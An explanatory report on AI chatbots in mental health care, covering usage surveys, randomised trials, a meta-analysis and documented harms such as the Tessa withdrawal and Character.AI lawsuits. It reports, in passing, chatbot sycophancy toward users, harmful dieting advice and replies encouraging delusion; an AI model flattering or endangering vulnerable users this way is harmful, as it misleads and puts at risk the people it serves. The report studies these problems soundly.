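# Should conversational AI be barred from mental health care or held to clinical standards?

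## What counts as mental health care by AI, and who uses it?

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations in text or speech. Most of it today runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People talk to this software about depression, anxiety, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, sometimes in products sold for that purpose but far more often in products sold for other purposes or offered for general use. Some lawmakers would bar AI from therapy unless a licensed professional conducts the treatment, while others would allow it under certain conditions.

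### Four kinds of product

The oldest therapy chatbots follow a script. Their designers write the replies in advance and arrange them in a decision tree, and the user's answer selects the next branch. These chatbots can only say what their designers wrote, which makes them predictable and rather stiff. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* that Wysa, an app that combines conversation with structured exercises, began this way. They add that the makers of such products now often claim to use language models too, so purely scripted chatbots are becoming rarer.

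A therapy chatbot built on a language model writes a new reply each time. The best-known example is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on cognitive behavioural techniques. Some of these systems are meant for use under a clinician's supervision. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which an avatar talks with the client and stores summaries for the supervising therapist. If the system detects suicidal intent, it ends the conversation, displays emergency numbers and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case.

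General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are not sold as therapy, but someone using ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet can also describe a panic attack in the same chat. Companion chatbots such as Replika play a friend, partner or character over a lasting relationship. Replika's maker does advertise benefits to mental well-being, as *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) documents. The company reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

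These categories describe how companies market a product better than how people use it. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which draws on a survey of 202 heavy chatbot users and 30 interviews, treats companionship as a spectrum that includes assistants. A product can also move easily from one category to another. OpenAI lets users publish their own versions of ChatGPT in an online store, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2024 analysis that found many of these were promoted as emotional support.

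### How a language model is trained

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. After this stage, the model is fluent and has stored a great deal of knowledge, including knowledge about therapy, but it does not reliably help users.

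The model learns that habit in the second stage. Developers usually start by having the model imitate examples of good dialogue. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. (Developers now add other signals, such as ratings by AI models.) Such ratings reward what pleases a reader in the moment, which is one suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when that isn't in their interest.

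Makers of therapy chatbots build on a model that has already gone through some or all of this. Experts fine-tuned Therabot, meaning they trained it further on material for its job. Kamber and colleagues instead had their system look up passages from the therapeutic literature before replying.

### Psychotherapy, CBT and the scoring of symptoms

Psychotherapy is treatment by conversation. A trained therapist assesses the patient, agrees with them on a problem and a goal, applies a method over a series of sessions and checks whether it is working. The therapist also has duties such as keeping confidences and acting when a patient is in danger.

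Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the therapy chatbot makers have copied most often, probably because it is so structured. It is based on the idea that how people interpret events shapes what they feel and do, and that the resulting pattern can keep itself going. For example, someone who concludes "I am a failure" after a bad week at work may stop answering messages and stay home, and so encounter nothing that contradicts the thought. A CBT therapist would have them write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and plan a small test, such as ringing one colleague. Treatment for depression often includes scheduling activities the patient has dropped, while treatment for anxiety often includes approaching the feared thing in graded steps. A session typically has an agenda, a review of last week's homework, work on one problem and new homework. A course commonly lasts eight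 to twenty sessions.

Acceptance and commitment therapy, which Kamber and colleagues class as a form of CBT, handles the same sentence differently. The therapist helps the patient to notice it as a thought and to act on their own values anyway, without arguing about whether it is true. The therapist does not simply agree with the sentence in either version.

Clinicians and researchers mostly use short questionnaires to measure whether any of this helps. The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. The patient answers each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7, for anxiety, has seven questions scored the same way, for a maximum of 21.

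| Severity | PHQ-9 total | GAD-7 total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

A score of 10 on either scale is the usual cut-off for further assessment, and many researchers count a five-point drop on the PHQ-9 as an improvement that a patient would notice. Neither questionnaire is enough for a diagnosis, which requires a clinical interview. The total can also be misleading, because someone with a "mild" PHQ-9 score of 6 may have reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead on the ninth question.

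### Where wellness support is said to end

Many companies describe their products as wellness support rather than treatment. The distinction is reasonable, because helping a healthy person sleep better or calm down before an exam differs from treating an illness. Mood diaries, breathing exercises and general encouragement count as wellness support, while a programme designed to reduce the symptoms of major depression counts as treatment. The difference matters because treatment attracts regulation, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration's legal definition of a medical device depends on the maker's intended use.

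These conversations are hard to classify because the maker's claims, the content of the conversation and the user's condition can suggest different categories. The same breathing exercise is wellness support when an employer offers it to the whole office and part of a treatment when a therapist sets it for panic disorder. A general-purpose assistant whose maker promises nothing about health may spend an evening working through the "I am a failure" exercise with someone who would score 22 on the PHQ-9. That conversation is not even wellness support if judged by the assistant's marketing, but its content and the user's condition make it look a lot like treatment without a therapist.

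Ordinary use of AI falls on both sides of the line between mental health care and other kinds of help. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 11% had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or mental health conditions and 11% to get advice or coping skills. It also found that 9% had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, and 7% had used it to decide whether to seek professional care. Respondents could belong to more than one of these groups.

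### How many people use chatbots this way

KFF found that 16% of US adults, and 28% of those under 30, had used AI for at least one of these mental health purposes in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a survey from the same month, reports that only 10% of adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since looking up the symptoms of depression counts in KFF's survey but may not in Pew's. Use varies more by age than by anything else in these data. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share who get emotional support from chatbots at 20% among people aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those over 65.

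Other estimates are much higher. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 and found that 35% used AI for mental health concerns at least once in a typical week. They classed 5.5% as heavy users, such as people who turn to it every day. But they recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against reading the result as a national estimate. That warning seems justified, because their weekly figure is well above the share of the same age groups who told Pew that they *ever* use chatbots for emotional support. Ueda and colleagues also defined mental health concerns broadly, from personal difficulties to diagnosed conditions.

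British figures raise the same problem of definition. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of a census-representative sample of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Those purposes included companionship and social interaction. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but among regular users of language models rather than all adults.

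The best source on young people is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 conducted in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8 million people. Use rises steeply with age. Before weighting, 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 (23 of 229) had sought such advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 (83 of 448). Of all those who had sought advice, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. The team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, found a rate of 13.1% in February and March 2025, so use seems to have grown by nearly half in well under a year, though the wording changed slightly between surveys.

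*Playing Games with My Heart* cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had tried an AI "companion" at least once, for any reason, including entertainment. When Pew asked teenagers specifically about emotional support or advice, 12% said they used chatbots for it, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

In the United States, probably between a tenth and a sixth of adults use chatbots for their mental health in some sense, and about a fifth of adolescents and young adults have done so.

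Most people who turn to AI for mental health support seem to use general-purpose assistants. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 349 Belgians who had used chatbots for this purpose, and 96% of the students and 87% of the general public had used ChatGPT. Replika and Character.AI, a platform for conversing with invented characters, were each used by less than 3% of either group. Few respondents had used products built for therapy. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom answered notices in newspapers and on LinkedIn, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and devoted users of companion apps may not have seen the notices. These limitations are unlikely to explain the order of preference, however.

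Emotional conversations are nevertheless a small part of what assistants do. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, which covers emotional support, advice and companionship. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is still 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

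### The supply of clinicians

The usual explanation for this use is that human help is scarce, which is true. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Mental health atlas 2024* (2025), a periodic survey of mental health systems, covers 144 countries. The global median is 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, according to *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, a summary from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Kamber and colleagues quote the same number from the 2020 edition, so the median has apparently not changed. But WHO's *World mental health today* reports barely more than one worker per 100,000 people in low-income countries and over 60 in high-income countries.

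Even the United States, near the top of that range, has gaps in care. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) cites figures showing that over 163 million Americans, close to half the population, live in areas short of mental health providers, and that nearly half of adults with a mental illness went untreated in 2024. Some people in shortage areas do get care, and some untreated people do not want any. Still, barring chatbots now would not make therapists available to their users.

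Yet scarcity explains only part of the demand. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured ones to have used AI for mental health (30% against 14%), which is consistent with scarcity driving use. But among people who had used AI for any health question, only 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, while 65% named wanting a quick answer. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about it. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support, and most were already in clinical care. The reason they gave most often was that they did not want to burden other people.

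Many users, then, use chatbots in addition to professional care, often without telling the professional. Among the Belgian students who were or had been in treatment, 83% had not told their therapist. It is less clear whether chatbot use eventually displaces professional care. In the survey by Ueda and colleagues, 28% of AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional thought their visits had become less frequent since they began using AI, but this kind of survey cannot show whether the chatbot was the cause.

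### The two policy options

A therapy ban forbids AI from delivering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Clinical standards are the conditions for allowing a treatment: evidence that it works, tested competence, supervision, monitoring after release, and someone liable when it goes wrong. An advertising ban is narrower than a therapy ban and forbids companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist or other qualified professional, whatever the system does.

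Legislators freely combine bans and standards. California's Senate Bill 903, which the governor vetoed in September 2026, would have prohibited companies from offering or advertising therapy by chatbot. According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill would also have let licensed professionals use AI for limited administrative or supplementary tasks, with the client's consent required before AI recorded a session. Clinical standards also involve a prohibition, since a product that fails them may not be offered as treatment. The two options differ most on systems that work without a therapist in the conversation, which could be permitted under clinical standards if they passed the tests but would be barred under a therapy ban whatever the results.

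## Does therapy by AI work?

In trials lasting a few weeks, people who use a therapy chatbot tend to end up less depressed than people on a waiting list. It is much less clear whether they do better than people given an alternative such as a CBT workbook or ordinary ChatGPT. The evidence on anxiety is weaker than the evidence on depression, and most of it comes from adults who were in no immediate danger.

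The most informative studies are randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference in their symptoms probably comes from what they received. Researchers often express that difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the groups' average outcomes divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In these trials the spread on the PHQ-9, the 27-point depression questionnaire, is typically four to six points, so a medium effect is a difference of two or three points.

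### The Therabot trial

The best-known result comes from a trial of Dartmouth's Therabot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reported on 210 US adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder (constant worry that is hard to control) or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users daily to start a conversation, and for four more weeks they could continue without prompts. The 95% who used it sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it.

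The National Elf Service, a website that reviews mental health research, reports the trial's results in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After four weeks, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and for weight concerns it was 0.82 and 0.63. Only seven people dropped out, which is very few for a trial of an app.

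*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists an effect size of about 0.85 for depression. Dividing the 3.5-point gap at four weeks by the spread of the changes gives only 0.58. The published figure probably comes from a statistical model that filters out some of the variation between people. By either figure, the effect is at least medium and is the largest in any of the trials described below.

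Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants felt able to trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. The trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so this finding compares participants' questionnaire answers with those of psychotherapy patients in other research.

Trained staff supervised Therabot, however, reviewing its replies after they were sent and contacting participants to correct inappropriate ones. According to Heinz and colleagues, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as when Therabot had given medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so few required staff to act. But 28 interventions among 106 people is more than one for every four users, though a few people may account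 for several.

The trial therefore measured the effect of Therabot plus a team of people watching it. Someone who downloads a chatbot at home usually has no such team. Heinz told Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

Other weaknesses concern the participants. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for a therapy app are presumably open to the idea. National Elf Service also notes that about 27% were already receiving other treatment. Randomisation should have spread those people across both groups, so this matters less than the lack of blinding. All the participants knew whether they had Therabot, and they scored their own symptoms. Those who had it may have rated their symptoms slightly more favourably than those still waiting for it, because they expected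 it to help.

### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

Depression also fell among people on the Therabot waiting list. Their average improvement was 43% as large as that of Therabot users at four weeks and 53% as large at eight weeks. Figures for the treated group alone leave this out. Im and Woo's table, for instance, lists a 51% reduction in depression for Therabot, but a good part of that reduction would presumably have happened without Therabot.

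People on waiting lists improve partly because they tend to join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and bad spells often lift. A high symptom score on the day of enrolment can also be partly chance, in which case the next score will probably be lower with or without treatment (regression to the mean).

A waiting list accounts for those influences, because both groups experience them. But the people with the chatbot also have a reason for hope, a daily reminder to look after themselves and the feeling that they are doing something about the problem. People on the waiting list may put off looking for other help because they expect treatment soon. These differences widen the gap between the groups even if the chatbot says nothing useful. An active control is a comparison group that gets another plausible activity, so that both groups have a reason for hope and something to do.

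Limbic, a British company that makes mental health software, ran a trial of this kind, described in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Over six weeks, 322 of them had Limbic's app, which talks users through CBT exercises, and 218 had a digital workbook with the same exercises on static pages. The company paid participants to fill in weekly surveys but not to use either product.

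People opened the app 9.6 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for the workbook, and spent 61 minutes with it, compared with 16. Yet the average depression score (PHQ-9) fell by 2.67 points in the app group and 2.68 in the workbook group. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group (3.13 points, compared with 2.46), although the rates of improvement did not differ significantly.

We can use these numbers to estimate how much the choice of comparison group matters. If Limbic had used a waiting list and the people on it had improved by one point, the app's advantage would have been 2.67 − 1.00 = 1.67 points. The spread of the changes in the trial was about 4.3 points, so the effect size would have been 1.67 ÷ 4.3, or roughly 0.39.

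| Comparison group | Its average PHQ-9 change | Advantage of the app | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose scores stay the same (imagined) | 0 | 2.67 points | 0.62 |
| Waiting list (imagined) | −1.00 | 1.67 points | 0.39 |
| CBT workbook (actual result) | −2.68 | −0.01 points | 0.00 |

The app and its users' progress are the same in all three rows. Limbic could have reported a small to medium benefit for depression if it had compared the app with a waiting list, but it compared the app with the workbook and could report only that people used the app more.

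Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is still useful when people would otherwise get no help for months, and the Therabot trial suggests that a supervised chatbot is better than nothing. But the benefits of conversation are the main reason to accept the risks of conversational AI, so a chatbot ought to do better than a workbook, which is cheap and cannot encourage a delusion.

Limbic's result also has a more pessimistic reading. The workbook group spent an average of 16 minutes with the material in six weeks, though the true figure is somewhat higher because about a tenth of them printed it out. So little reading is unlikely to have caused most of the workbook group's 2.7-point improvement. If the passage of time and weekly questionnaires caused it, they may have caused most of the app group's improvement too.

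McFadyen and colleagues argue against this reading because the improvement was larger than is typical on waiting lists, and because people who spent longer with either product improved faster. Neither point is very strong. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.6 points in only four weeks, although they had more serious conditions and probably more room to improve. And people who are motivated or already recovering may use an app more; McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between use and improvement is correlational.

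A better defence of therapy chatbots is that Limbic's participants used theirs for only an hour over six weeks, little more than one ordinary therapy session. Therabot's users spent about six hours. Perhaps a chatbot that people used more would beat a workbook. Testing this would take a trial of a chatbot like Therabot against an active control, which Heinz and colleagues themselves call for.

### ChatGPT, scripted chatbots and a nurse as the comparison

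Most people who turn to AI for support use ChatGPT, so it matters whether a chatbot designed for therapy does any better. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this over three weeks in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They recruited 185 adults and analysed data from 147. They asked one group to hold nine sessions with ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which the conversation moves quickly from the problem to a small practical step. They asked a second group to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The rest only filled in the questionnaires but knew they would get ChatMind afterwards, so they were effectively a waiting-list group.

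Both chatbots reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 more than completing the questionnaires alone did, ChatMind by 2.7 points (an effect size of 0.47) and ChatGPT by 2.5 points (0.44). Their effect sizes differed by only 0.03. Both gains fall short of the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, which also measures how far depression interferes with daily life.

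The trial does not establish that the two chatbots are equally good. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect, and their results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either chatbot. Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% did not complete the final survey, while its participant table gives a dropout rate of 52%. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Still, the trial does not support the belief that a therapeutic design makes chatbots more effective.

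Another question is whether generative AI, which writes new replies, improves on older scripted chatbots. For *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues gave 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot, a CBT chatbot, for two weeks. One version followed a script and the other used a language model for parts of the conversation.

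Users of the generative and scripted versions of Woebot were about equally satisfied and felt about equally close to the chatbot. Users agreed with the generative version's summary of their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But the researchers did not measure symptoms, so the trial cannot show whether more accurate summaries led to better health.

The Woebot trial has an advantage over the others because participants did not know which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the scripted group, which suggests that most people in both groups believed they had the generative version. This kind of blinding is possible only when the comparison is another chatbot.

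The remaining comparison is with a person who is not a therapist. In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline in Reducing Anxiety*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) assigned 124 Hong Kong parents to a chatbot or a nurse hotline between October 2022 and March 2023. The chatbot mainly answered health questions, including questions about COVID-19 vaccination. Depression and anxiety scores fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the hotline group.

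But the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly, and only that comparison tests the chatbot against the hotline. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the second questionnaire, while 21 of the 62 in the hotline group did not. The average participant had a PHQ-9 score of about 5, which means almost no depression to treat. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, and a conversation that ended minutes ago cannot have changed those. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI can replace human help.

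The table shows the four trials that measured depression. Positive effect sizes favour the chatbot named first.

| Trial | Comparison | Length | Dropout | Effect size for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot v. waiting list | 4 weeks, plus 4 without prompts | 7 of 210 | 0.85 (0.58 by simple division) |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic's app v. CBT workbook | 6 weeks | 17% missed the last survey | 0.00 |
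| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind v. questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 37% or 52% | 0.47 |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind v. ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 37% or 52% | 0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | Health chatbot v. nurse hotline | Before and after a conversation | 0 of 62 v. 21 of 62 | 0.18, not significant |

### The pooled result

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It pooled 14 randomised trials published by March 2025, including those of Therabot, Limbic's app and the Hong Kong chatbot. The average effect on mental health problems was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The average effect is therefore probably above zero, but the interval only just excludes zero. For depression alone it was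 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96). For anxiety it was 0.43, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The variation between trials is more important than the average. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting is expected to fall, and it ran from −0.85 to 1.67. The pooled evidence is therefore consistent with a new chatbot either doing considerable harm or working better than most established treatments.

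This wide range is unsurprising, because the pooled trials tested very different uses of chatbots. Besides therapy chatbots, they include a trial in which ChatGPT told surgical patients about their anaesthesia and others in which chatbots helped Chinese students who were nervous about speaking English. These uses may well calm people down, but an average across all the trials is a poor guide to how someone with major depression will respond to a therapy app.

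The trials also have quality problems. Using a standard checklist, Zhang and colleagues judged nine of the 14 to raise some concerns about bias and five to be at high risk of it. They also found signs of publication bias, since clearly positive results were about 3.5 times as likely to appear in the pool as weaker ones. Such a bias normally makes a treatment look better than it is, but their statistical correction for it raised the estimate, which mostly shows that such methods can do little with 14 trials.

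One of their findings seems to contradict the argument about waiting lists but does little to weaken it. Trials with passive controls, such as waiting lists, did not report significantly larger effects than trials with active ones. The estimated difference was 0.20 in the expected direction, but the margin of error was so wide that the real inflation could be zero or several times that size. Their "active" category also included routine care, which may be minimal.

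Zhang and colleagues found a significant difference between kinds of chatbot. Those that mainly offered company and emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those that mainly helped with tasks, such as exercises, had almost none. If this difference holds up, short-term relief may come more from feeling heard than from therapeutic technique. But it may not, because the comparison rests on few trials that differed in many other ways.

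### Rated skill and actual recovery

The most impressive result for AI therapy comes from *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems et al., 2026), which did not test whether patients got better. The study randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a single live session with a licensed human CBT therapist, a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or one of the same models inside software from Limbic that steers and checks its replies. Then 22 clinicians rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

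They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), on which trained raters score how competently someone conducted a CBT session. It covers skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient, asking questions that help the patient examine a thought, and agreeing on homework. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (2026), an article by a regulatory consultancy, reports that the models with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 and the plain models 3.2. The models with the software also outscored the human therapists, and about three quarters of these models' sessions passed a mark that only the best tenth of the human sessions reached.

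The volunteers' own ratings of the AI and human sessions, however, were statistically indistinguishable, according to Limbic's summary of the work by Rollwage and colleagues.

This is strong evidence that a language model can conduct what experts regard as a good CBT session, at least judging by the transcript. But the CTRS measures what the therapist does, so the result doesn't show that patients recover. In the earlier example of the person who thinks "I am a failure", a rater can see that the therapist asked for the evidence and suggested ringing a colleague, but not whether the person made the call or was any less depressed a month later. Even among human therapists, researchers have generally found only a weak link between rated competence and patients' improvement.

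The study's design makes skill an even weaker guide to recovery. Much of a course of CBT involves going back over what has happened since the last session, which a single session cannot test. The volunteers had concerns such as low mood or worry and reported no risk of harming themselves. Limbic also built its software around CBT procedures, and the CTRS measures how well those procedures are followed, so a very high score may reflect that design.

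Limbic's own trial suggests that the gap is real. The app used the same type of added software but did not improve symptoms more than a workbook did. The two results are compatible because most participants used the app only briefly, and many never tried the guided sessions, which rely most on the software. Participants who completed guided sessions improved more in anxiety than other app users, but they had chosen to do so, so the sessions themselves may not explain the difference. Together, the two studies establish that this type of software can earn excellent ratings for skill even when the product gives its users no measurable advantage.

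Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users outside the experiment. Limbic's summary reports that 52% of the users with the most exposure to the added software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. However, exposure was not randomly assigned. The software is most active in structured sessions, and people who persist with those may be more motivated or less ill to begin with. Some users were also seeing human therapists in the British National Health Service. The difference is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it does not establish that the software caused the higher recovery rate.

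### Exclusions, funding and the counting of harm

Researchers kept people at high risk out of most of these trials. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who were in therapy, said they might harm themselves or others, took recreational drugs more than weekly, or drank ten or more units of alcohol a week (about a bottle of wine). Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition. These rules protected participants, but they also removed many of the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

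None of the five trials enrolled minors, either. Zhang and colleagues found only one study of adolescents among the 26 in their wider review, and it appears to have tested a chatbot that helped schoolchildren with English reading. Yet many adolescents already turn to chatbots when they feel low.

The follow-up is also short. The longest of the five trials, Therabot's, followed people for eight weeks, and depression often returns after months or years. Researchers have followed users of some older products for longer. Im and Woo list a text-message CBT programme for 103 young adults, which had an effect on depression of about 0.76 and a three-month follow-up. They also list a Korean insomnia app with a four-month follow-up, which improved sleep but not depression or anxiety. Both studies suggest that automated programmes can produce large benefits, but neither tested a freely conversing language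 model.

Developers tested their own products in most of these studies. Dartmouth College funded the trial of the chatbot its researchers built. The Woebot trial's authors all worked at Woebot Health, and Limbic researchers wrote up the workbook trial and the study of rated skill. Kuta and colleagues, who work at universities, recruited partly through a wellness app with the same parent company as ChatMind. Such ties can influence what researchers compare, measure and publish.

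A company's stake in a product does not make all its research worthless. Limbic wrote the workbook its app was compared with, so it could have made the comparison easy to win. It still published the finding that the app reduced symptoms no more than the workbook did, which makes that finding more credible. Favourable results from companies deserve more caution until someone without a stake in the product repeats them.

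Researchers looked for harm in very different ways. The Therabot team reviewed conversations and counted how often staff had to act. Limbic asked participants every week about any new adverse physical or mental health event, whether or not it was related to the product. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one, ranging from injuries to work stress, but none of the events met the international criteria for a serious adverse event. Woebot's researchers monitored adverse events during the trial, then read all 2,207 replies the language model generated. They found no breach of their rules against behavior such as diagnosing or giving medical advice.

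Their review also found a bad reply that broke no rules. A user wrote only that they felt hungover, and Woebot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories." A count of rule violations misses such replies, and a weekly question about adverse events may miss them too, since a user who likes the answer has nothing to report. Both methods may also miss slower harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot or a decision to put off seeing a doctor.

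Older trials provide even less information about safety. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots, most of them scripted or only partly generative, and marked safety as "not reported" for all but one, the study of Therabot.

Even careful monitoring could not have detected rare harm in samples of this size. When an event does not occur in a group, by a common rule of thumb, its highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of people in the group. Limbic observed no serious adverse events among 322 app users, so the true rate over six weeks could still be as high as 3 ÷ 322, or just under 1%. The real rate may be far lower, but at that upper limit, more than 9,000 of a million similar users would have a serious adverse event.

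## What harm has been documented, and did the chatbots cause it?

People have died by suicide, killed a relative or lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, and some of the published replies are ones no competent therapist would give. It is much harder to tell whether the chatbots caused these harms, because a chat log shows what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. The randomised trials do not settle the question either, because most excluded people at high risk and all were too small to detect rare events. The remaining evidence is lawsuits, doctors' reports, company estimates and a few experiments on loneliness.

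### The withdrawal of Tessa

An early and fairly clear case involved Tessa, a chatbot built to prevent eating disorders. University researchers had designed it as a scripted programme, and in a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk, the scripted version reduced their concern about weight and shape. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was closing its telephone helpline and directing people to Tessa.

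That May, a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder published advice from Tessa to cut calories and weigh herself every week. Such advice can be dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity took the chatbot offline. Tessa's operator had added a generative AI feature, so the public was not using quite the same product as the women in the trial. The episode is good evidence that Tessa gave bad advice, but nobody showed that the advice made a user ill.

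### What families allege and what courts have found

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American lawsuit alleging that an AI company's chatbot caused a death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot playing a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024.

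The judge let most of the plaintiff's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim, so the ruling established nothing about why Setzer died.

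JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle before trial, and that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are not public, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are weak evidence about whether the chatbots caused the harm.

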